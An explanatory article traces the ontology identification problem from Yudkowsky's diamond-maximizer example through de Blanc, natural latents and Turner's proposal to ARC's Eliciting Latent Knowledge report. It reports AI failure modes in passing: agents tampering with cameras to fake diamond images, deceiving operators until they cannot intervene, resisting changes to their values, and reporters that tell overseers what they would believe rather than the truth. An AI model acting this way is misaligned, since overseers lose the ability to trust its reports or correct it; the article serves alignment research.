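# The ontology identification problem: from Yudkowsky's Arbital page to Eliciting Latent Knowledge

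## How a goal loses its target when the world model changes

The ontology identification problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making artificial intelligence pursue the goals its designers intend. Suppose the designers give an AI a goal about something in the outside world, such as a material or a group of people. They have to state the goal in terms of how the AI represents the world at that moment. When the AI learns more and its representation changes, the original statement of the goal may refer to the wrong thing or to nothing at all.

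In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions. Its *world model* is whatever it uses internally to represent its surroundings and predict what will happen. An *ontology* is the set of basic kinds of thing that a world model uses, such as atoms, fields or people. A chemist of 1850 and a particle physicist can both predict that a match will burn, but they would give quite different lists of what exists. A *utility function* is a rule that scores possible outcomes, and the agent tries to maximize the score. Outcomes that have not happened yet exist only in the model, so the utility function must take the model's descriptions of them as input. A utility function written for one ontology therefore works only with models that use that ontology, roughly as some programs open only one file format.

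Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the problem at length in *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital. Yudkowsky conceived the Arbital website, and the programmer Alexei Andreev built it. According to Andreev's *Arbital postmortem*, they began in January 2015 and hoped to make a better Wikipedia, with one concept per page and AI safety as the main subject. Arbital never attracted enough writers, and the project stopped in 2017. The team behind the forum LessWrong later moved the pages there (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*).

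The page almost certainly dates from 2015. Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015), a companion page he began on 27 April and last revised on 17 December that year, already points to it. MIRI researchers were discussing the problem before that. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed it among the institute's open technical problems. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, worked through a short version of the same diamond example and credited a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc with introducing the problem.

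Yudkowsky's one-line version of the question, which survives in the page's revision history on LessWrong, is how to link an agent's utility function to its model of the world when nobody knows what that model will look like. A solution would keep the agent working towards the same external facts while its representation of them changes. (The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, later used the name for a narrower task.)

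### Why diamond

Yudkowsky wanted a goal so simple that nobody could blame the difficulty on the complexity of human values. He chose a *diamond maximizer*, an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. He defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (sharing electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. In a fuller version, he adds up the time all such atoms spend bonded this way, so longer-lasting diamond counts for more.

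Even this definition of diamond was wrong at first. Early drafts of both pages gave each atom three carbon neighbours, which describes graphite, and a reader named Malcolm Ocean asked whether it should be four.

The example also assumes away several other difficulties. The agent has unlimited computing power, so the program's speed doesn't matter. In the simplest version it runs on a processor outside the physical universe, so it cannot damage or rewrite itself and need not model its own hardware. It meets no other agents like itself, so the decision theory puzzles about agents that predict each other don't arise. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that the main remaining difficulty would be ontology identification. If nobody can write the program even under these assumptions, neither slow computers nor complicated values can be the whole explanation.

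Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, commented on the page that he doubted diamond was much easier than the things people care about. If he was right, the simplification helps less than it seems to, though it still makes the failures easier to see.

The programmer does not know what diamond ultimately consists of or where it appears inside the agent's model. A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, a proton consists of quarks, and there may be something beneath quarks that physicists have not found. Even a programmer who knew the physics perfectly could still be unable to tell which of the model's ones and zeroes stand for carbon. In a companion tutorial, now on LessWrong, Yudkowsky describes the first problem as binding a goal to an unknown territory and the second as binding it to an unknown map. He then tries two designs for a diamond maximizer, the first of which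 fails because the map is unknown and the second because the territory is unknown.

### AIXI and pictures of diamonds

The first design starts from AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its inputs. Each explanation is a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer program, that takes the agent's actions and predicts what the agent will sense and what reward it will receive. AIXI initially gives simpler programs more weight, shifts weight towards those that predict well, and then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across the weighted programs.

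Replacing the reward with diamond is difficult because the programmers understand only each program's output, which has to match a format they know, such as the stream of bits from a webcam. A program that predicts the webcam perfectly presumably represents the outside world somewhere in its working memory, perhaps atom by atom. But there is no general rule for counting diamonds from an arbitrary program's memory.

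Yudkowsky's extreme example on Arbital is a program that correctly predicts AIXI's inputs by simulating a large universe, finding a superintelligent civilisation that evolves inside it, and giving that civilisation a motive to predict the next input. To extract the amount of diamond from this program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and locate the concept closest to "diamond". Even then, the civilisation would need to have already worked out how much diamond there is in the outer world where AIXI acts. The utility function would have to handle this absurd case because AIXI's hypotheses include every computable program.

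The programmers can then score only the agent's inputs. They could reward it for seeing pictures of diamonds, but it would then arrange to see them, for instance by building a second machine that takes over the webcam and plays it the right images. Soares and Fallenstein likewise argue that any very capable agent whose score depends on its observations is likely to seize the channel that delivers them. They add that punishing the agent for trying would only give it a reason to deceive its operators until they could no longer stop it.

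### AIXI-atomic and the computer outside the world

If programmers cannot read an AI's hypotheses, they could restrict it to hypotheses they can read. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who know about atoms but have not yet discovered the nucleus. They build AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI that considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Every simulation represents each atom as a token with a type number, such as 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it has bonds with. The programmers can then easily count diamond by finding each type-6 token whose list contains exactly four other type-6 tokens.

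Yudkowsky works around two side problems so that they don't distract from the main one. First, classical physics gets some everyday facts badly wrong. For example, it predicts that a hot object radiates unlimited energy at short wavelengths. He therefore lets the programmers add whatever ad hoc rules they need to reproduce everything they have observed so far. Second, nothing in a universe of atoms marks where the agent is, so he puts one giant computer running the agent in each simulated universe and gives the agent a known function for translating simulated light on its webcam into webcam data.

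The agent then runs as AIXI does. It assigns starting probabilities to the atomic universes and updates them on what it senses. It takes the action with the highest expected number of diamond-bonded carbon atoms over some period.

Experiments eventually reveal that the real universe contains nuclei and obeys quantum mechanics, but this is not true in any of the agent's hypotheses. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* later pointed out that AIXI's reasoning works by assuming that the true world is among its hypotheses. AIXI-atomic lacks that guarantee, in exchange for hypotheses that people could read.

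The agent still has to explain the experiments. It can do so by supposing that the universe of classical atoms contains an enormous computer, also made of them, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. This theory seems silly to a human, but it is probably the simplest one that fits the data among theories that contain only classical atoms.

The counting rule then applies to the universe outside the simulation, since that is where the type-6 tokens are. On this theory, diamonds in the world humans inhabit are patterns in a computer's memory, so they don't count. AIXI-atomic therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined outer universe. Yudkowsky admits that it isn't obvious what this would look like in practice, but the agent would no longer have any reason to make the diamonds its programmers wanted.

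Letting the agent consider quantum universes as well doesn't help if the utility function stays the same. The function searches those universes for type-6 tokens, finds none, and returns the same score whatever the agent does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence has brought the agent to 99.9% credence in quantum universes and 0.1% in an atomic universe that runs a simulation. The agent can build diamond factories, or it can send out an odd pattern of signals that would lead to slightly more diamond around the outer computer if that computer existed.

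| Hypothesis | Credence | Score if it builds factories | Score if it sends signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum universes | 99.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Atomic universe running a simulation | 0.1% | 10 | 50 |

The expected score of the factories is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. For the signals it is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, so the agent sends the signals. If the utility function could have counted, say, a million units of real diamond from the factories, their expected score would have been about 999,000, and the agent would have chosen them instead.

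The result is the same for any constant, not only zero. If the constant is *c* and an action scores *V* in the atomic universe, its expected score is 0.999*c* + 0.001*V*. The first term is the same for both actions, so the signals still score 0.04 higher. If the agent instead gives the quantum universes zero probability and the atomic one 100%, the scores become 10 and 50, and the signals again score higher. This is why Yudkowsky treats assigning a constant utility to a class of universes as equivalent, in its effect on behaviour, to assigning them zero probability. In his metaphor, the agent cares only about diamond made of fundamental carbon.

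More evidence does not help either, because the agent ranks the two actions the same way even if the 0.1% falls to one in a trillion. The ranking changes only when the probability is exactly zero, and then all actions tie. Soares describes the same outcome, in which the agent is indifferent within the hypothesis it considers nearly certain, so the tiny remaining probabilities determine what it does.

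Yudkowsky concedes that a programmer today would not make this particular mistake, since physicists now know about nuclei and quantum fields. But he argues that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, so it is risky to assume that nothing lies beneath them.

### Rebinding the goal

When the agent discovers nuclei, people would want it to conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and to keep making diamond. Yudkowsky uses the term *utility rebinding* for redefining the terms of a utility function so that they pick out the intended things in a new ontology. He writes on Arbital that there was no candidate formula for this, let alone one that gave the commonsense result. He sketches several avenues of research but presents none as a solution. Asking the programmers is an obvious fallback, but "programmer" is itself a term in the agent's goal,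 and a shift in ontology could break that too.

Yudkowsky gives a similar example in humans, of a person who reads that reality is only atoms and the void, and despairs of finding room in it for love, free will, or even people. On his account, human desires evolved to respond to how the brain represents things like faces and landscapes, and a description in terms of atoms does not trigger them. Most people seem to get over this, which is some reason to think that a mind can rebind its values to a new world model, but we would still need to work out how to write down the procedure.

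Rebinding can also require a decision that the programmers never made when they specified the old goal. For example, they may not have decided whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. It has six protons and behaves chemically like ordinary carbon-12, but it is heavier because it has eight neutrons instead of six. On his *Diamond maximizer* page, Yudkowsky stipulates that any number of neutrons will do, but he could write that only because he already knew about neutrons. Programmers who had never heard of them would have left the question open without noticing.

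Which isotopes the agent counts as carbon can make a noticeable difference to its score. The tutorial on LessWrong calls carbon-14 the second most common form of carbon, but that is carbon-13, which makes up about 1.1% of natural carbon. Suppose the agent decided that only carbon-12 counts. An atom in a natural diamond would then score only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12. The chance of that is 0.989 to the fifth power, or about 94.6%, so the agent would exclude more than 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond.

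Either answer about carbon sounds arbitrary to humans, but that isn't true of Yudkowsky's second case, which is whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense that people should care about it a great deal. Someone who had met only humans and rocks would never have needed to ask this. Once people learn that minds have parts, they can describe a creature that has some of the parts and lacks others. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and no recursive language (language in which phrases nest inside phrases). Yudkowsky supposes for the sake of argument that nobody disputes these facts, yet they leave the question open. Any redefinition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities answers it, even if unintentionally.

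This makes the problem look worse than a technical one, because a perfect rebinding formula would apparently have to contain the right moral views. Yudkowsky suggests separating out a part of the problem that doesn't require them. If carbon-12 were the only isotope, there would be no edge case to decide, but the agent would still need some way to get from "type-6 token" to "nucleus with six protons", and in 2015 nobody could state how to do even that.

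### Trouble before any new physics

Yudkowsky expected the trouble to arrive long before an AI overthrew physics, because of the unknown map. A real agent has limited computing power and cannot track every atom, so it would model the world at several levels of detail. It would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings for aerodynamics and in terms of atoms for chemistry. It would always have a reason to reorganise its model, because a more efficient representation saves computation.

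In the tutorial's example, programmers show an AI graphite, carbon nanotubes and a diamond on its webcam and watch which parts of the model become active. They find what looks like the concept of carbon and attach the goal to it. Then the AI revises its internal representation to compute faster, without learning anything new about diamonds, and the programmers no longer know which part of the model represents carbon. Yudkowsky thought that only agents with rigidly fixed representations, or agents with goals about their own inputs, would avoid this problem.

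Yudkowsky also thought that nobody knew how to describe such an agent properly. He said nobody had proposed a formalism for doing probability theory with a model of several levels, even with infinite computing power, and Soares likewise suspected that progress would need a better understanding of such models. Pärnpuu (2016), a philosophy student at the University of Tartu, argued in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that the name covers many problems of differing difficulty, and that changes in level of detail are one broad family among them. That seems right, and Yudkowsky's two unknowns are already an example of this. Moving carbon to a new place in memory is different from discovering that there are no fundamental carbon atoms, and a method that handles the first might be useless for the second.

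A commenter under the Arbital page called the problem an artefact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the agent's ontology, which the commenter considered an almost obvious dead end even for diamond. The commenter argued that a realistic agent would learn what "diamond" or "programmer" refers to from what it perceives. If its model of physics changed, it could learn the word again in the same way, but more likely its beliefs about the word would shift along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter had put this argument to people at MIRI, who fell back on a subtler justification that none of them had published.

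The objection seriously weakens AIXI-atomic as a picture of how things would go wrong, since hardly anyone would propose building such an agent, but it has less force against the problem of the unknown map. Even if an agent has learned what diamond is, and so has the concept somewhere in its model, its designers still have to connect the goal to that concept and not to whatever produces convincing pictures. The commenter partly agreed, saying that there does seem to be a real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world, but complained that Yudkowsky had found a very strange way to attack it.

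## Ways to find the same concept in a new model

### De Blanc's map between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) called the problem an ontological crisis and proposed a way to translate the goal into the new ontology. Yudkowsky later wrote that nobody had a candidate formula for utility rebinding, but de Blanc had already published one for a very restricted kind of model.

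De Blanc's models are simple enough to write out completely. Each has a finite list of hidden states, which the agent cannot observe directly. For each action *x*, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. One more table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model is O₀ and the new one is O₁.

The programmers defined their utility function U on the states of the old model, O₀. De Blanc therefore looks for a map φ from each state of the new model to a state of O₀, or to a probability distribution over several. The agent scores a new state by translating it with φ and then applying U, written U∘φ.

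To choose φ, he adds a second map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse, and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, let the old model predict what an action will do, and translate the answer back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. Translated states should also produce the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is zero when the approximation Q equals P and grows as Q gets worse. The best pair of maps minimises this total, with sums over all actions:

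Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in both sensor terms. That must be a slip, because the matrix sizes then don't match, and the explanation beside it gives the form above.)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps between the two models, improved them in small steps, and ended at several different local optima. The best of ten runs gave the map below. The last column, which is not in the paper, applies the same map to a different goal.

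| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still walks to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But the middle square has no counterpart, so the map splits it. With the other goal, the agent would treat the middle square as half as good as the real thing. This is the same problem as the carbon-14 question, and the method resolves it with a fraction that depends on the shape of the two models, not on what the programmers would have wanted.

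De Blanc remarks that translating a state there and back nearly recovers it, but this overstates his own results. The two end squares of the new corridor come back as themselves, but squares 2 and 4 do so only 72% of the time and the middle square only 28%.

The criterion also depends only on how states behave. Two states of the old model may give the same readings and respond identically to every action, like a diamond and a perfect fake in a box nobody can open. Swapping them then leaves the total unchanged, even if the programmers gave one a utility of 1 and the other 0.

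Small errors in the map may be worse than large ones. Pärnpuu's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, reproduces researcher Stuart Armstrong's ranking, by danger, of what an ontological crisis might do to a utility function. Armstrong considered the most dangerous outcome to be a new function that resembles the old one plus a lot of noise, because people would find the change hard to detect. He ranked a completely scrambled goal that the agent cannot influence near the bottom.

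De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large models. It needs a table with a row and a column for each possible state of the model, and a program with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The method also assumes that the sensors, the motors and the length of a time step stay the same. De Blanc expected programmers to specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. They can do this only if they know roughly what the agent might discover.

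### The remedies on Arbital

De Blanc starts with two models whose states are already specified. Yudkowsky was more worried about finding anything at all in a model that nobody designed, and his Arbital page sketches several ways to do this.

One way is to make the agent think in a language that people can read. Yudkowsky calls this a *transparent prior*, where a prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with. AIXI-atomic also had a readable language, but it could describe only atoms. Yudkowsky wants one that can describe any computable world without counting every possible program as an explanation. His example, which he labels unrealistic, is a dynamic Bayesian network, a graph of variables whose arrows show what influences what from one moment to the next. He believes, though he had no citation, that such networks can imitate any computer with limited memory. Because they are causal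 models, a goal could refer to "the cause of this picture", which has no clear meaning inside an arbitrary program.

A language this general can again make the diamonds hard to find. Perhaps the network can only naturally predict the agent's inputs by simulating another program that simulates the world, in which case the diamonds are inside that inner program. Yudkowsky hopes for a richer language of objects, causes and categories of similar things, in which the best explanation of the data would already contain diamond as, say, category 803,844, but nobody had one. Pärnpuu suggests starting from formal logic or Cyc, a project to write down human common sense as an ontology. But a language in which the simplest description of the universe uses human categories would already have much of the answer built into it.

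Even if somebody found such a language, the programmers would still need a way to locate category 803,844 for the goal. Yudkowsky suggests searching for it by structure. A program would look for things made of six Xs near six Ys and six Zs, which share Xs with four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron. The programmers would not need to know the category's number, and they could run the same search again whenever the model changed.

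Yudkowsky's sketch searches for atoms with six electrons, six protons and six neutrons. That describes carbon-12, so a literal search would miss the carbon-13 in every natural diamond. A looser description would include carbon-13 but might also match other things. The programmers also have to guess how the model will represent carbon. If it represents an engagement ring as one hard, expensive object, the search won't find any groups of six particles. Pärnpuu describes the same requirement in terms of *bridge laws*, which philosophers of science use to connect a category in one theory to a category in another. A good bridge law connects heat to molecular motion, but there may not be one for pain, since a human and a chimpanzee could both feel it while in quite different physical states.

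If the goal is whatever the search returns, the agent might also gain by changing the world so that the search returns something plentiful. Yudkowsky says a solution would have to rule this out. He wants the agent to treat the boundaries of "diamond" as a historical fact that its future actions cannot alter.

Instead of describing diamond, programmers could show the agent pictures labelled "diamond" and aim the goal at whatever caused them. Yudkowsky barely developed this idea. A picture has many causes, including the stone, the camera and the person who chose the label. Adding pictures of glass and sapphire labelled "not diamond" would rule out the camera, since it took those pictures too, but the agent could still settle on "something the labeller took for a diamond", which fits every label, including the mistaken ones.

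The stub includes a security note about what Yudkowsky calls Christiano's hack. An advanced agent might believe that distant superintelligences run many simulations of agents exactly like it. If most agents with its inputs are simulated, the most likely cause of its diamond pictures is a computer running a simulation. A distant superintelligence could then make the agent's goal refer to anything it liked by predictably choosing what to simulate.

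Searching by structure and searching by cause can both return several candidates. Yudkowsky thinks the agent should then ask its programmers, who could settle which one they meant, instead of maximising a weighted mixture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gives equal probability to real diamond and to a lookalike that costs a tenth as much. One diamond has an expected score of 0.5. Ten lookalikes cost the same and have an expected score of 5, so an agent maximising the mixture makes only lookalikes.

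To ask its programmers the question, the AI has to find them in its model. They may be easier to describe than most things, as the agents who caused the AI's code to exist. But Yudkowsky expects problems whether the definition is specific or general. If "programmer" means whoever appears on a certain webcam, the goal is again about the AI's inputs. If the definition is general enough to still work with a new webcam, a new ontology can break it like any other term. He advises writing down what the definition depends on in either case, which is sensible but doesn't remove the dependency.

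### Learning the concept again

The commenter who called the problem an artefact of the diamond example would skip most of this and let the agent relearn its concepts from experience. After six months and several discussions, the commenter still considered the objection serious and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had come up with it independently.

Yudkowsky counts ontology identification among the problems "more likely to be averted in practice". Programmers might be able to read changes to the AI's model as fast as they happen. Routine changes might leave some levels of the model unchanged, or come with a known relation between the old and new models, the kind de Blanc tried to compute. Yudkowsky finds this most plausible for an AI that carries out orders, does not improve itself and runs on algorithms people understand. He still thinks the problem is worth studying, partly because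 it shows why nobody can write a utility function by hand.

So the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. Relearning a concept probably copes with most of the changes a real system would go through, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will learn the same concept each time. An agent that learned "diamond" from labelled pictures could relearn it under new physics as "whatever the labeller would call a diamond", because both concepts fit the evidence. A guarantee would have to depend on some property of the concept itself.

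### Natural latents

The strongest later result of this kind is a theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025). They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with entirely different concepts. A *latent variable* is a variable that an agent infers rather than observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out hers.

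The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

In other words, Λ accounts for all the information the two parts share. It satisfies *redundancy* if either part is enough to work out Λ. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. Temperature is the standard example. Any sizeable region of a gas at equilibrium is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one region give almost no further information about those in a distant one.

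Wentworth and Lorell first prove that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Roughly, whatever information X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through the mediator. If a fact can be worked out from either one alone, they share it, so the mediator must contain it.

Now suppose that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. If Alice's also satisfies redundancy, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Only natural latents, which satisfy both conditions, have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is a function of each only if she can work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires.

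The result still holds with small errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In their example, someone flips a coin in two sets of 1,000 flips. The coin's bias is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One agent thinks in terms of the bias, and the other only asks whether heads or tails came up more often.

Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority result is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same winner. They disagree mainly when the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the doubtful range covers about 0.06 of the possible biases, and within it the winner is uncertain by roughly one bit. That suggests an error of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. The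 theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority result to within twice that, about 0.12 bits. (Working it out directly gives about 0.04, so the guarantee is rather loose.)

The translation works in only one direction. Heads also wins whether a coin lands heads 60% or 99% of the time, so knowing the majority result is not enough to recover the bias.

The first theorem is fairly encouraging for diamond. If a stone is cut in half, and X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of the two halves, either one is enough to tell whether the stone was diamond. By the theorem, any model that fully explains why the halves resemble each other must determine that fact, whether it describes them with atoms, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of. "Person" looks much less promising, because it is hard to think of two separate parts of the world that would each reveal whether a chimpanzee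 counts as one.

But the theorem assumes that the agents agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ and on the probability of every outcome for them. AIXI-atomic's trouble began when its predictions turned out wrong, so the guarantee covers only the parts of the world that its old model predicted correctly. Bob's latent must also explain the whole relationship between X₁ and X₂. Finally, natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed with certainty from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once that quantity is known.

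Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists and doesn't provide one. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which latents. The translation can also be arbitrarily complicated. Yudkowsky's program that predicts its inputs by simulating a civilisation could satisfy the theorem's conditions. The amount of diamond would then be a function of the program's memory, but somebody would still have to decode the simulated civilisation to find that function.

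The theorem does give a reason to expect that different minds will often have the same concepts available. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents, since these are the smallest summaries that still explain how the parts relate. They also argue that babies must already have picked out the likely meanings of a new word, since they learn it from a handful of examples.

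### Turner's proposal and Soares's reply

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Alex Turner (2022) relies on the same expectation to avoid defining diamond. Turner would start with a large neural network that has already learned about the world from data and has presumably formed a concept of diamond. The trainers would reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. Turner argues that the simplest change that fits these rewards is a tendency to approach whenever the diamond concept is active. Harder tasks, each ending at a diamond, would keep strengthening that tendency as the agent became more capable. Once the agent could reflect on its own training, it would resist changes to its values that led to fewer diamonds. It would value typical diamonds the way people value friends without defining friendship.

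Soares replied that the training would also instil a liking for glitter, cut stones and being near diamonds, along with goals more related to thinking well. He argued that nobody could predict which of these would win when the agent resolved its conflicts. He added that this was not Yudkowsky's original problem, which was meant to teach people how to aim a mind at a target. Turner had already said that he was not proposing a diamond maximizer, and he thought that building one was a bad choice of problem. He answered the objection about conflicts by saying that an agent sufficiently attached to diamonds would reject any resolution that left it without them.

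That answer works only if the agent is attached to diamonds in the first place, and Turner lists whether it would be as an open question. Another is how an agent that believed it was a robot would decide what it means to be near a diamond after discovering that it runs on a server farm. Turner expects the first question to be easier, because researchers could look inside a network early in training and check which concept the rewards strengthened.

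## Training a model to report what it knows

Turner proposed training an agent to value diamonds. Several months earlier, in December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had set the more modest goal of training a model to tell people truthfully whether a diamond is still where they left it. ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), set out the general problem, usually abbreviated ELK, of training an AI to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check.

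### The SmartVault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with so many sensors and moving parts that an AI has to operate it because no person could. The core of the AI is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these forecasts, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose forecast would get a high rating.

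A plan can get a high rating by keeping the diamond safe, or by letting a thief take it and putting a picture of it in front of the camera. An AIXI agent rewarded for pictures of diamonds fails in the same way. But a predictor that correctly forecasts what the camera will show after the theft must presumably represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" More cameras might also help, but the researchers didn't want safety to depend on an arms race between people's sensors and their AI.

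To analyse the idea, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, the kind of graph that Yudkowsky suggested for his transparent prior. The predictor enters the first part of the video and the planned actions, then infers everything else, including the rest of the video. The people who label the training examples also use a Bayes net, but with different variables. Theirs might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor's has a variable for what is at each point in space. Real predictors are surely messier, but a method meant to work for any predictor has to work in this simple case too.

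The obvious training method is to reward correct answers in situations that people fully understand, and hope the reporter stays honest in harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It would find the diamond's location in those variables and check whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing only the video and the actions.

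| Case | Is the diamond in the room? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label the case correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| Obvious tampering, such as a fake screen with a visible tear | No | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| Undetectable tampering | No | "No" | "Yes" | No |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, and the training data cannot include that row. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the other reporter because it copies those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, since the problem is hard enough without mistakes.

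### Better training data

The report proceeds as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method could produce a bad reporter.

The builder first changes who supplies the labels. A person operates the vault, tries to fool others who are watching the video, and then says what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred ways to hack the camera. The operator uses hack 9, while an observer checks for hacks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. The breaker responds with a more diligent human simulator that checks for all hundred. It would detect any hack a human operator would think of, but would still miss one based on physics that nobody knows, such as an attack that exploits an odd fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory.

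AI assistants could teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but object to the cost. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks by many small adjustments, may acquire knowledge far more efficiently than anything like science. They compare AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second system might cost much more to train. ARC wants a method that adds little to the cost of an ordinary AI, so that developers have no economic reason to skip it.

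People might instead adopt whatever gradient descent finds. In *imitative generalization*, a speculative method, a program searches for the change to the human model that would let people predict best. People then answer questions using the improved model. This works if the search adds facts about transistors without changing the concepts "diamond" and "robber". But the best model may have no variable for either, a problem called *ontology mismatch*. People can then use the model to predict the video without being able to say whether the diamond is safe.

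The report compares the situation to aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code. We might eventually find ourselves in it, and might recognise the right match once we saw it. But nobody has described how to recognise the right match in an arbitrary model, a difficulty much like that of Yudkowsky's unknown map. Trainers could try to avoid it by making the predictor use human concepts, as with his transparent prior. ARC's problem statement rules this out if the predictor then forecasts noticeably worse or takes much longer to run.

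Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the case where the predictor reasons by probabilistic inference and the main task is to match its model to the human one. They consider a mismatch in fundamental physics, like AIXI-atomic's, useful to imagine but unlikely to occur. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which the model's internal categories are neither larger nor smaller versions of ours and might not look like categories at all.

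### Penalising the wrong reporter

Even if both reporters answer every training question correctly, the trainers could penalise some other property of the human simulator, such as its size. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world, while the translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of variables. But the human model has a fixed size, and the dictionary may grow with the predictor. Suppose the human model takes a billion parameters and the dictionary takes one for every thousand in the predictor. With a predictor of 100 billion parameters, the dictionary takes 100 million, so a size penalty favours the translator. With a predictor of 10 trillion, the dictionary takes 10 billion, and the penalty favours the simulator.

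A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to infer what a person would believe, whereas the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even looking up those conclusions could be slow, and simulating a person may take little computation if the training questions don't require difficult inferences. The trainers would need questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. Asking about an encrypted message wouldn't work, because it could be hard for both. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less decisive than the earlier ones and left open whether a clever dataset could overcome it.

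"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers rewarding reporters that answer from an early stage of the predictor's computation. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that the robber took the diamond, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out what the video will show. The breaker then imagines a robber who first rigs the camera perfectly and only afterwards decides whether to steal. What people will believe is now settled before what happens to the diamond, so a reporter can answer early by predicting their beliefs.

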